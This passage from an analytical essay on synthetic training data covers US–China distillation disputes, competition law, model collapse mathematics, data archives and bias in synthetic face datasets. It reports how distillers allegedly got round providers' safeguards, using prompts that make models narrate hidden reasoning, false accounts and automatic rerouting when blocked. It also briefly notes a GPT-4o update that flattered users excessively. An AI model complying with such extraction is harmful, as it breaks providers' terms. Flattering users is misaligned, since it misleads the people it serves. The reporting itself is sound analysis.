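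Owners can also hide part of the output. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is more useful for training than the answer alone because a student model can imitate each step. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Distillers have looked for ways around this. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, American agencies found prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This narration may differ from the original trace, but a student model could still learn from it.

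Withholding a model is the most complete form of control. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which had learned from Behemoth, a far larger model that it was not releasing. Only Meta could use Behemoth to train student models. This advantage matters little for rephrasing web pages, where small teacher models do well, but it probably matters a good deal for hard reasoning.

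In September 2026 the American agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which is more troubling for small developers. The Next Web points out that any customer wrongly suspected would receive worse answers and have no way to know. That customer could be a start-up generating data for a permitted purpose. If it checks its data by scrolling through samples, as most practitioners in the study by Kapania and colleagues did, it would probably train on the altered answers and blame its own methods.

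### The dispute between the United States and China

Companies made the first accusations. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had said that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, issued a memorandum promising to help American companies coordinate their defences. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the administration as trying to be tough on China while preserving open AI development.

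On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory. The Next Web reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted. They accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They alleged that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The companies allegedly disguised their requests by using false accounts and resellers that strip out identifying details, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies believed that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

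The agencies also challenged the best-known evidence that newcomers can build leading models cheaply, which is DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million for the model that made it famous. The agencies said this figure left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If the agencies are right, other developers can still save money by distilling a stronger model, but only if someone else has paid to build that model and they can access its answers.

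China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published soon after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, it argued that the Americans had no evidence. It added that Chinese models come out very soon after the American ones and that some already lead the world. The short gap would be a good argument against distillation if a laboratory had to wait for a rival's latest model before starting, but it is less persuasive if the laboratory has been collecting answers from earlier versions for months, as the agencies allege.

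The ministry had a stronger case when it called distillation a normal technique that American firms also use. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it replied to the September advisory by noting that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. NVIDIA has done this with Alibaba's Qwen. *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the fullest version of the defence. It notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built two celebrated early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, from the outputs of GPT models or conversations with them, and that few people then called it theft. It also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind Cursor, which developers discovered was built on Moonshot's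 Kimi K2.5. The company started from Kimi's published parameters, which is reuse rather than distillation, but the example does show that technology moves in both directions between the two countries.

The Fudan article also raises a question of fairness. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly taken from pirate libraries. A company that trained on other people's writing without asking is poorly placed to call it theft when others train on its model's outputs.

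These arguments work well against the idea that distillation is wrong in itself, but they do much less to justify using false accounts. Alibaba publishes Qwen under a licence that lets NVIDIA train on its outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access on terms that forbid using the outputs to train rival models. Someone who thinks those terms should be unenforceable may not care about this difference, but if anyone could freely distil a new model soon after its release, the company that paid to develop it would have less reason to develop the next one, or at least to let the public use its best models.

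#### How much distillation explains

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model to solve a hard problem and then reuse the answer as often as they like. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.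 Kapania and colleagues have a similar worry about start-ups.

American and Chinese officials had discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to CyberScoop, the security agencies had described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

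Distilled text is unlikely to form the bulk of these models' training data, because the reported volumes are too small. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would total 32 billion tokens. The *K2-Horizon* team got nearly forty times as much, 1.2 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, from freely available teacher models. The true total could be higher, because Anthropic will not have detected every exchange and those with coding agents can be very long, but the gap is large. The Fudan article also points to DeepSeek's more efficient designs for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, and such designs cannot be copied from a rival's answers.

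A small amount of data can have a large effect if it supplies what a laboratory cannot make itself. The Shanghai project used only a few thousand worked solutions to hard problems, for which a strong teacher model matters most. On this reading, both sides are partly right, because Chinese laboratories did most of the work of building their models, but some of the most valuable training examples may have come from America.

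Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that increasingly effective defences against distillation were partly responsible, which suggests that distillation does contribute to such models. But this is one anonymous account, and the model's size, about 3 trillion parameters, may also have contributed to the delay. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. For Moonshot, a shortage of processors seems to be a bigger obstacle than losing access to other models' outputs. Its main worry is computing power, and it expects the gap between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses access to processors abroad, which a US rule of 19 November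 aims to restrict.

### Where open datasets get their teachers

Most small developers download datasets that someone else has generated, so the important question for them is which model generated the data. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) examined 27 widely used open datasets for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. American models, mostly OpenAI's GPT family, generated 82 per cent of the rows released in 2023. In 2024 the rows were split between American and European models. In 2025 Chinese models, led by DeepSeek and Qwen, generated 98 per cent.

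These percentages are imprecise. A row may contain an instruction, an answer or a long reasoning trace, and a dataset that stores eight attempts at each problem counts for eight times as much as one that keeps only the best. Voronoi advises readers to treat the sizes as rough estimates. It could not attribute datasets whose makers did not name a teacher model, and one or two very large releases dominate each year's figures.

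NVIDIA's Nemotron, the largest dataset, dominates Voronoi's figures for 2025. Without it, the share of rows from Chinese models falls from 98 to 88 per cent, and the share from other countries' models rises from 2 to 12 per cent. If all of Nemotron counts as Chinese, the remaining data must be about one sixth (2/12) of the total and Nemotron about five sixths, though rounding could move that share a few points either way. The 98 per cent therefore largely reflects one American company's choice of teacher model. This is consistent with NVIDIA's technical reports, which name Qwen models as the main teachers for *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

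Counting datasets instead of rows gives a steadier measure. Nine of the eleven datasets from 2025 (82 per cent) used Chinese teacher models. The shift to Chinese teachers is therefore real, although eleven datasets are too few to measure it closely. It concerns only post-training; the pre-training collections that Niklaus and colleagues compared included many tokens from American and European models.

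DeepSeek-R1 accounts for much of the change. Voronoi reports that it became the default teacher for open reasoning datasets after its release in January 2025. At the time, OpenAI hid its models' reasoning and forbade customers to train competing models on their outputs, while DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning trace and allowed anyone to distil the model. This made R1 the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to publish a dataset of reasoning traces, so OpenAI's restrictions may have helped move dataset makers to a rival's models.

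This is good evidence against the strongest version of the dependence argument. The incumbents of 2023 could not keep newcomers reliant on their models for even two years. Downloaded weights also give newcomers more security than any API can, because the owner cannot switch them off and the Apache licence states that its permissions are irrevocable.

Small developers still depend on the companies that publish models, however. Most of these datasets came from two Chinese developers' models, and a small developer who wants a better teacher model next year must hope that DeepSeek or Alibaba will publish one. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, notes that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama, so the leading supplier can change quickly. Companies publish weights for commercial reasons, which can also change. Governments could also interfere. According to the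 Chinese Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Their appeal suggests that many of them see no adequate replacement.

The open-weight teachers may also depend on closed ones. If distillation from Claude and GPT helped make the Chinese models good at reasoning, stronger safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI will eventually affect developers who have never used either model, because the next free teacher will come later or improve less. GLM-5.5 may be an early example, if Z.AI publishes its weights as it has with earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is another source, and the *K2-Horizon* team used it alongside Qwen3, which is an easy way to avoid relying on one supplier.

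### Competition law

Legal scholars had begun to consider synthetic data as a competition question before these disputes became prominent. Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey (2024) argued in *Synthetic Data: Legal Implications of the Data-Generation Revolution* that it could lower barriers to entry in markets where incumbents owe their position to large collections of recorded data, because newcomers could generate data they had no opportunity to collect. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, in its 2023 report on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses), and France's Autorité de la concurrence, in a 2024 opinion on generative AI, also treated data as one of the scarce inputs a new developer needs, along with computing power and skilled staff. In 2024 the British authority reported more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large technology firms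 to model developers.

The disputes since then suggest that access to a strong teacher model should be considered a separate input. Gal and Lynskey's argument still holds for a firm that can generate good data with its own model or a free one. It fails where an incumbent owns the only adequate teacher, because the incumbent can then use contract terms to recreate the barrier that synthetic data was supposed to remove.

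A newcomer would find it difficult to get a court to strike down those terms. American antitrust law seldom obliges a company to help its competitors. European law is somewhat more favourable. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by refusing one of them access, even if the outsider could survive without it. An AI company that sells access to its model has arguably opened a platform in this sense. But the newcomer would first have to prove that the company is dominant, and the company could respond that newcomers can train on the outputs of other models, including several paid ones and free open-weight ones such as Qwen.

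In December 2025, the European Commission opened a related investigation into whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos while barring rival developers from doing the same. That case concerns human-made data, but a similar objection could apply to a company that trains its small models on a teacher model's outputs and forbids competitors to do so, although that company at least built the teacher itself.

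During 2026 governments intervened in this market mostly on grounds of national security. Besides the advisory and the chip rule, there was a bill against the theft of American AI models, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April. The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* presents the view of Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, that raising barriers to entry in the name of security could stifle AI development worldwide. Information sharing among AI companies is one such measure, and it deserves particular attention from competition authorities. The Fudan article, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft to work on safety.

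Companies commonly warn one another about fraud, and a false account blocked by one provider may well reappear at the next. But American law is much stricter when competitors agree on whom to refuse than when each decides alone. If the three companies could refuse customers jointly, a small developer whose requests looked suspicious to one could lose access to all of them.

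## Model collapse and control of human-made data

A firm that could train indefinitely on its own models' outputs would have little reason to worry about another company's terms, and might not need the public's data either. James Steinhoff takes the second possibility seriously in *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (2022). Data-intensive companies get much of their data by watching people, which the public and regulators increasingly resist. Synthetic data gives these companies a way to meet their needs without watching people. Steinhoff argues that it also suits a deeper tendency in capitalism to make the cycle of investment, production and profit depend less on human beings. Machine learning automates other kinds of work, and a firm that no longer needs human subjects for its training data can also automate part of the work of producing machine learning.

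If Steinhoff is right, people lose a form of leverage. Users who refuse tracking, or a regulator who bans it, can constrain a firm only while it has no substitute for the data.

Susser and Seeman (2024) warn in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data* that firms can use synthetic data to build face recognition for public places or software that tracks employees. Such a firm may watch fewer people while training its system but many more once it is in use. Susser and Seeman also argue that a synthetic dataset contains no more empirical information than the data used to generate it. For example, a model trained on ten case reports of a rare disease can write ten thousand more, but they won't show how an eleventh patient fared.

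For a single round of generation, this limit is less severe than it sounds. In the experiments described earlier, rephrasing text improved models without adding facts, and a program that checks a proof adds information that no one's text contained. The danger grows when developers repeat the process, training each model on the output of the one before. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

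### Why repetition narrows the data

Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the square of the standard deviation. The first model draws M heights, fits a bell curve to them and discards them. Each later model draws M heights from the previous model's curve and fits a new curve to them.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the M heights from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, so the heights lie slightly closer to it than to the true centre. On average, the estimate is therefore too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M. Each generation repeats the shrinkage:

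expected variance after n generations = σ²(1 − 1/M)^n

| Samples per generation | Expected variance left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The average of 37 per cent is higher than the typical result because a few runs in which the variance grew raise it. In about half of all runs with 100 samples, less than 13 per cent of the variance is left after 100 generations.

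Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even then the variance in any single run shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a fall and a rise of the same percentage leave the variance smaller than it started. For example, a fall of 50 per cent followed by a rise of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original. The average across runs stays at σ² because a few runs have enormous variance, while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks.

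Rare cases disappear first. A kind of record that makes up 1 per cent of the data has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if the next model learns only from that sample, no later generation can recover it. In the bell curve, suppose the variance has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value and the centre has not moved. The share of heights more than one original standard deviation from the centre falls from 32 per cent to 10 per cent, and the share more than three away falls from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 1.4 million. Very tall and very short people would be almost absent from the data, although most people would still find someone of about their own height.

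Large samples greatly slow model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed a similar process in which a list of possible outcomes shrinks to one. The expected number of generations before that happens is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy, or variety, of the original data. They conclude that with as much text as the public web contains, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

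Real models can lose variety much faster, because sampling is only one source of error. A model may also be too simple for the data or imperfectly trained, and developers often set it to favour its most likely outputs. If this setting removed a tenth of the variance in each generation, only 35 per cent would be left after ten generations, however large the sample.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

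Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage in the collection, and fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original text. When each generation's training data included a random tenth of the original, performance declined only slightly.

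The paper appeared in *Nature* and its jackrabbit example became well known, but the experiment was a harsh test because the models were tiny and generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which favours typical text. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the perplexity curves in an earlier version of the paper. Perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's level, so the later models were worse but far from useless.

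Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that developers throw away old data. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, and each model generated a dataset as large as the original. Test error rose with each generation when they replaced the old text with the new, but stayed level or fell when they added the new text to all the earlier data.

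They also proved a result for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is c × n. If the data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. Here c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is now the variance of the noise, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples added each time. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, c is 0.1. After 100 generations the error is 10 if the developer replaces the data and 0.16 if the developer keeps it. The reason is that the hundredth generation of examples makes up only a hundredth of the pile, and squaring the error reduces its effect to a ten-thousandth.

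Generating more synthetic data does not give the same protection as keeping the original data. If the developer discards the original but makes each synthetic dataset larger than the last, the terms in the sum become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The error is then 0.52 after 100 generations and continues to grow slowly without limit.

The language test started with TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its result supports keeping a good original collection, whether or not people wrote it. In a separate test on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly as data accumulated. The generated faces continued to vary by gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories, so a bound on average error does not guarantee that uncommon details survive.

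### Why researchers still disagree

Some later work reaches much more pessimistic conclusions. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) write that collapse is generally irreversible and that larger models are more prone to it.

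Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, while in the proof about 0.1 per cent it means that adding more data stops helping. A model whose error levels off has collapsed by the second definition but not by the first. When a graph showed the error of an image generator doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off, one team called this collapse and another took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

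Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error under laboratories' current practices, but they do expect some rare data to be lost, at a rate nobody can yet predict. *Collapse or Thrive*, which compares three ways of using synthetic data, also finds that developers can contain the problem. This seems the better reading of the evidence, because the pessimistic theorems mostly concern unfiltered synthetic data, and models trained on large amounts of filtered synthetic text, such as those in *K2-Horizon*, plainly work. But *K2-Horizon* took its data from other developers' teacher models and mixed in web pages, so it is not a closed loop.

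### What an outside check adds

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1 per cent of the correct value on 20 per cent of problems. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that accurate on 60 per cent of problems. But when the model chose among the candidates by its own confidence, accuracy was only 19 per cent, so finding the good answers required an outside check.

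The check doesn't have to be perfect. For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the chance that the check accepts a right answer and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.2, the limit is 80 per cent. Below it, most of the answers that survive are right, and above it most are wrong. A stronger model does not necessarily make a better check. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, the newer Llama 3 selected worse training examples than Llama 2 did.

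In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degenerated. But their theory, which again concerns linear regression, predicts that over many generations the model ends up at the "knowledge center" of the person or system doing the checking. If the check is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter check changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) likewise describes checking as relocating collapse more than eliminating it.

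Strict checks on synthetic data can also do harm in the short run. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a check that measures errors exactly. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the check first reduced the error and then increased it, partly because too few examples passed. If most of the error comes from the model itself, a tight check also tends to keep examples the model already fits well. Adding some randomness to generation helped, up to a point, because it produced more varied examples to select from.

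Developers still need a standard for checking synthetic data. In mathematics and code, a program can often supply it, so firms may need very little new human-made data. No program can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful or a description of village life is accurate, so developers need people's judgments or records of what people have said and done. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that each check synthetic data against their own partial collection. Each check is biased towards the data that organisation holds, and repeated training can cause the collapse the check was meant to prevent. For example, a hospital with few elderly patients might reject realistic records of old people because they look unusual. Whoever has the broadest data can therefore run the best checks, as well as train on more data.

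### Archives, licences and users

Shumailov and colleagues suspected that their results implied a "first mover advantage" for firms that gathered web data before generated text spread. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, develop this into an argument about competition. They argue that generated text fills a growing share of the web, and that developers cannot reliably detect it or trust the date stamps on pages. Data collected before 2022 is almost certain to be free of generated text, while each later newcomer has to collect from a more contaminated web. The successful incumbents' products also cause most of that contamination.

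They compare data from before 2022 to low-background steel. Nuclear explosions from 1945 onwards left traces of radioactivity in new steel, so makers of sensitive instruments looked for older metal, including from German warships scuttled in 1919. In Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*, Chiodo says of data, "Everything before the date is 'safe, fine, clean'". In this account, the most valuable archives are private. Companies that ran e-mail, messaging, spell-checking or photo storage before 2022 have vast collections that no newcomer can copy from the web.

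Licences are a second source of advantage. Aaron Snoswell, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes OpenAI and others as racing to secure exclusive partnerships with owners of large private collections, such as Shutterstock, the Associated Press and News Corp. A news agency offers more than its archive because its reporters keep producing new articles. How far such deals shut out rivals depends on how exclusive they are. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shutterstock had also made agreements with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. Even where a deal is not exclusive, a start-up might be unable to afford a similar one.

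Live users may matter more than archives or paid workers as a source of human data. When a chatbot user picks the better of two answers, the company gets a human judgment for free, and Burden and colleagues note that millions of users can supply far more of these judgments than a paid workforce. They describe a lock-out effect in which a newcomer needs a good product to attract users but needs users to build a good product. Users also keep providing new outside checks on the model's answers. For example, a programmer who pastes an error message back into the chat has tested the answer, which gives the company a result that no archive contains.

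Business customers' data may be the most useful of all. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (William Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) argues that leading laboratories have strong incentives to learn from this data, because it would widen their lead over open-weight models and eventually let them compete with their customers. The laboratories say they do not train on such data. Dinneen and Vagle predict that this commitment will weaken as market power grows. Their worry is reasonable given the incentives, but it is not evidence that any laboratory has broken the commitment.

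A firm with a hundred million users learns more from their feedback about what pleases them than about what is true. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This fits the prediction by Yi and colleagues that a model drifts towards whatever its check rewards.

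These advantages count against part of Steinhoff's forecast. Synthetic text can replace much of the text that firms once scraped in bulk, but the human-made data that remains valuable increasingly comes from observing people as they use the product. A company might stop tracking people across the web and still record every correction they make to a chatbot's answer.

### How newcomers manage without archives

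Private archives from before 2022 do not seem essential to building a competitive model. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023 and had no e-mail service or social network from earlier years, yet their models soon competed with American ones. The small developers described earlier, who relied on NVIDIA's published collections or on Wikipedia, also had nothing like Google's or Meta's stock of private messages and photographs.

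This is good evidence that a developer can do without a private archive. It doesn't show that anyone can do without human-made data, because all these projects drew on pages that people had written, either directly or through a teacher model trained on them. If the allegations of large-scale distillation are true, DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have benefited indirectly from data held by the American firms. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included a large private archive from before 2022. Only the owners of such archives can run this test, and they have little reason to publish the results.

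Public collections of human-made data reduce the advantage of holding private ones. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying large parts of the web since 2008 and lets anyone download the old copies. In 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, began listing other early sources on a website named after low-background steel. According to The Register (2025), they include the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of the code on GitHub from February 2020. The Internet Archive has saved a trillion web pages for people to read, but that doesn't mean it supplies the whole collection to developers or has the right to. Schaeffer and colleagues think no one needs to set aside clean data because the leading laboratories have already collected it. That data would help a start-up only if the start-up could get it too.

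The comparison with steel also fails. Lab News' *Lab Babble* points out that scientists needed fairly little of the old metal and that modern steelmaking produces clean steel. Better filtering could likewise produce clean text. Unlike steel, text also goes out of date. An archive that ends in 2021 contains nothing about later laws, software, medicines or slang, so its owner needs recent human-made data too. If such data becomes scarce, developers may have a reason to pay the communities that can supply it.

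The law may now be a larger obstacle for new companies than contamination. Anthropic, founded in 2021, also began without a popular platform, and later agreed to the pirated-books settlement mentioned earlier. A company starting today knows what such copying can cost, so it must either pay for good human-made writing from the outset or do without some of it. Early firms trained their first models before those costs were clear, and they would keep that head start even if nobody ever demonstrated model collapse outside a laboratory.

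Burden and colleagues doubt that existing competition law would open the archives. A European claimant must prove that the owner is dominant and usually also that its refusal to share data is abusive and unjustified, and the owner can cite privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Germany introduced a special provision on access to data in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective, perhaps because start-ups that need investment do not plan their business around suing large technology companies. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest a data trustee, an independent body that would store clean data and give developers access for a fee, with some of the royalties going to the main contributors. They also want large platforms to let rival AI services reach their users, so that newcomers can gather their own feedback.

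They admit that such a store would attract hackers and would have to remain trustworthy for decades. For sensitive material they propose federated learning, in which the holder keeps the data and shares only changes to the model. If a court made an e-mail provider open its pre-2022 messages to start-ups in this way, the provider would lose market power, but more companies would be training on the messages, and the people who wrote them would gain no say over their use.

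## Whether synthetic data represents the groups it depicts

E-mails and photographs at least show people as they presented themselves. In synthetic data, a curator decides how people appear. Someone who orders 10,000 synthetic faces must decide how many are women, which skin tones and hairstyles to include, and which faces count as Black or Asian. Someone who generates customer complaints decides how a pensioner or a recent immigrant writes. A model trained on the results learns these choices as if they were facts about people. Whitney and Norman warn that a privileged few can "define a face, train a model based on that definition" and judge the model by racial boundaries they drew themselves.

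Synthetic data can lead to diversity-washing, which means making a dataset look representative without fixing the underlying failure of representation. This can happen without bad faith. Suppose critics point out that a face dataset contains few Black women, and the developer responds by generating 10,000 images of Black women from photographs of 20. The count is now higher, but the new images contain only what the generator could learn from those 20 women's photographs. Critics can also no longer cite the low count, which was their most obvious evidence of the problem.

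### The facial recognition case

Whitney and Norman base the idea on an evaluation of facial recognition software that one of them had worked on. Companies often advertise accuracy of 97 per cent or more, but they tend to measure it on good photographs, while the police may have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The evaluation was meant to stop unfounded accuracy claims from influencing criminal cases.

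The evaluators started with CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of celebrity photographs taken from the web. For each test, they chose one person and assembled a "digital lineup" of other, mathematically similar faces. They degraded the person's photograph step by step and recorded how often the software still picked out the right face.

The degraded copies made the test more realistic but could not make it more representative, because they added no new actors. Degradation may also affect groups unequally. For example, a filter that darkens an image could erase more detail from a dark face than from a pale one, and the evaluator would then be measuring the filter's effect as well as the software's performance. The evaluators kept the proportions of visible features, such as skin tone, in line with those in acceptable real datasets. Whitney and Norman present unequal degradation as a risk but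 do not report measuring it.

The evaluators also wanted to test the software on kinds of images missing from its training data. Synthesis AI (2021) sold a tool for generating faces and described its 40,000 facial models as the largest and most diverse collection available. Users could specify age, race, gender, hair, pose and lighting. When the evaluators first asked the tool to randomise race, most of the faces it returned were white, although the set looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women. The tool lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women, and the imbalance remained when the evaluators tried to correct it.

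A random draw from a library tends to reproduce the library's imbalances. If white faces make up four fifths of a library, they will make up about four fifths of a random set. Whitney and Norman give no counts, and this was an early trial of one product, which may have improved later. But anyone who had checked only the gender balance would have found nothing wrong and could have trained a biased model.

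### What 511 scans can supply

Whitney and Norman's other example is FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 face images that Microsoft published for research. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fake it till you make it* how they built the set from three-dimensional scans of 511 people, an average of about 196 faces per scan (100,000/511). Whitney and Norman count only 30 Black men among the 511 people, and even fewer people in several other groups, including Black women and Arab men. At the average rate, those 30 men account for about 5,900 faces.

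The program fitted a single multidimensional bell curve to the face shapes of all 511 people and drew new shapes from it, rather than making 196 variants of each scan. It then covered each shape with skin copied from one of 200 scans, without blending them, so the skin from each of those scans appears on about 500 faces. Finally, it added clothes, sometimes headwear, and hair from 512 styles made by digital artists. It chose every element at random and independently of the others.

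This procedure misses a good deal of real variation. If one Black man in 50 has a certain facial feature, there is a 55 per cent chance (0.98^30) that none of the 30 scanned men has it. If the scans lack it, rendering more faces cannot add it. Skin varies even less. If the 200 skins have the same mix of people as the scans, about 12 come from Black men, and those 12 are used on nearly 6,000 faces.

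Features that occur together in real people are also separated in synthetic faces, because a Black man's skin is usually placed on a face shape drawn from a distribution that mostly describes other people. Whitney and Norman stress that much of the diversity in real faces comes from cultural practices that are meaningful to the people who follow them. In FaceSynthetics, a headscarf is one of 36 pieces of headwear that the program can put on anyone.

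Black men account for 30 of the 511 scans, or 6 per cent, which is roughly their share of the US population, so the scans do not greatly under-represent them in proportional terms. But 30 is a small number, and how much a generator can learn about variation within a group depends on how many members of that group are in its training data. Small groups therefore need more than a proportional share of scans.

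In Microsoft's defence, the dataset was meant to train models to find landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and to label which parts of an image show hair or skin, not to tell individuals apart. Twelve skins may well be enough for those tasks, though probably not for teaching a model to distinguish one man from another. On their project page, Wood and colleagues report that landmark detectors trained only on synthetic faces worked well on real photographs of people of varied ages and ethnicities. They also acknowledge that diverse output requires diverse source data. FaceSynthetics is therefore good evidence of what a generator can leave out, but not of how many errors a recognition system would make as a result.

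#### Who decides which group a face belongs to

Even counting how many people from each group appear in a synthetic dataset depends on how someone labels them. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic Based Face Recognition* (2024) points out that synthetic people cannot report their own ethnicity, and that observers' judgments of real people's ethnicity often differ from what those people report. Datagen, an Israeli company that closed in 2024, generated 50,000 identities from about 1,000 scans. It assigned each an age, ethnicity and gender with the help of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to words, and then checked the results with its own models. If CLIP associates "African" with a narrow range of faces, a dataset with perfectly balanced labels will include only that range of African faces.

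Customers then chose from the company's categories. *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference* (Jacobsen, 2025) reproduces the menu of ethnicities, which offered African, East African, Hispanic, Mediterranean, North European, Southeast Asian and South Asian. Africa had two overlapping entries, and a customer who wanted Korean or Chinese faces had no obvious option. The sociologist's objection is partly that such lists reproduce stereotypes, but customers also cannot balance a dataset for a group that the vendor has left off the menu.

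### Writing about a group and writing by it

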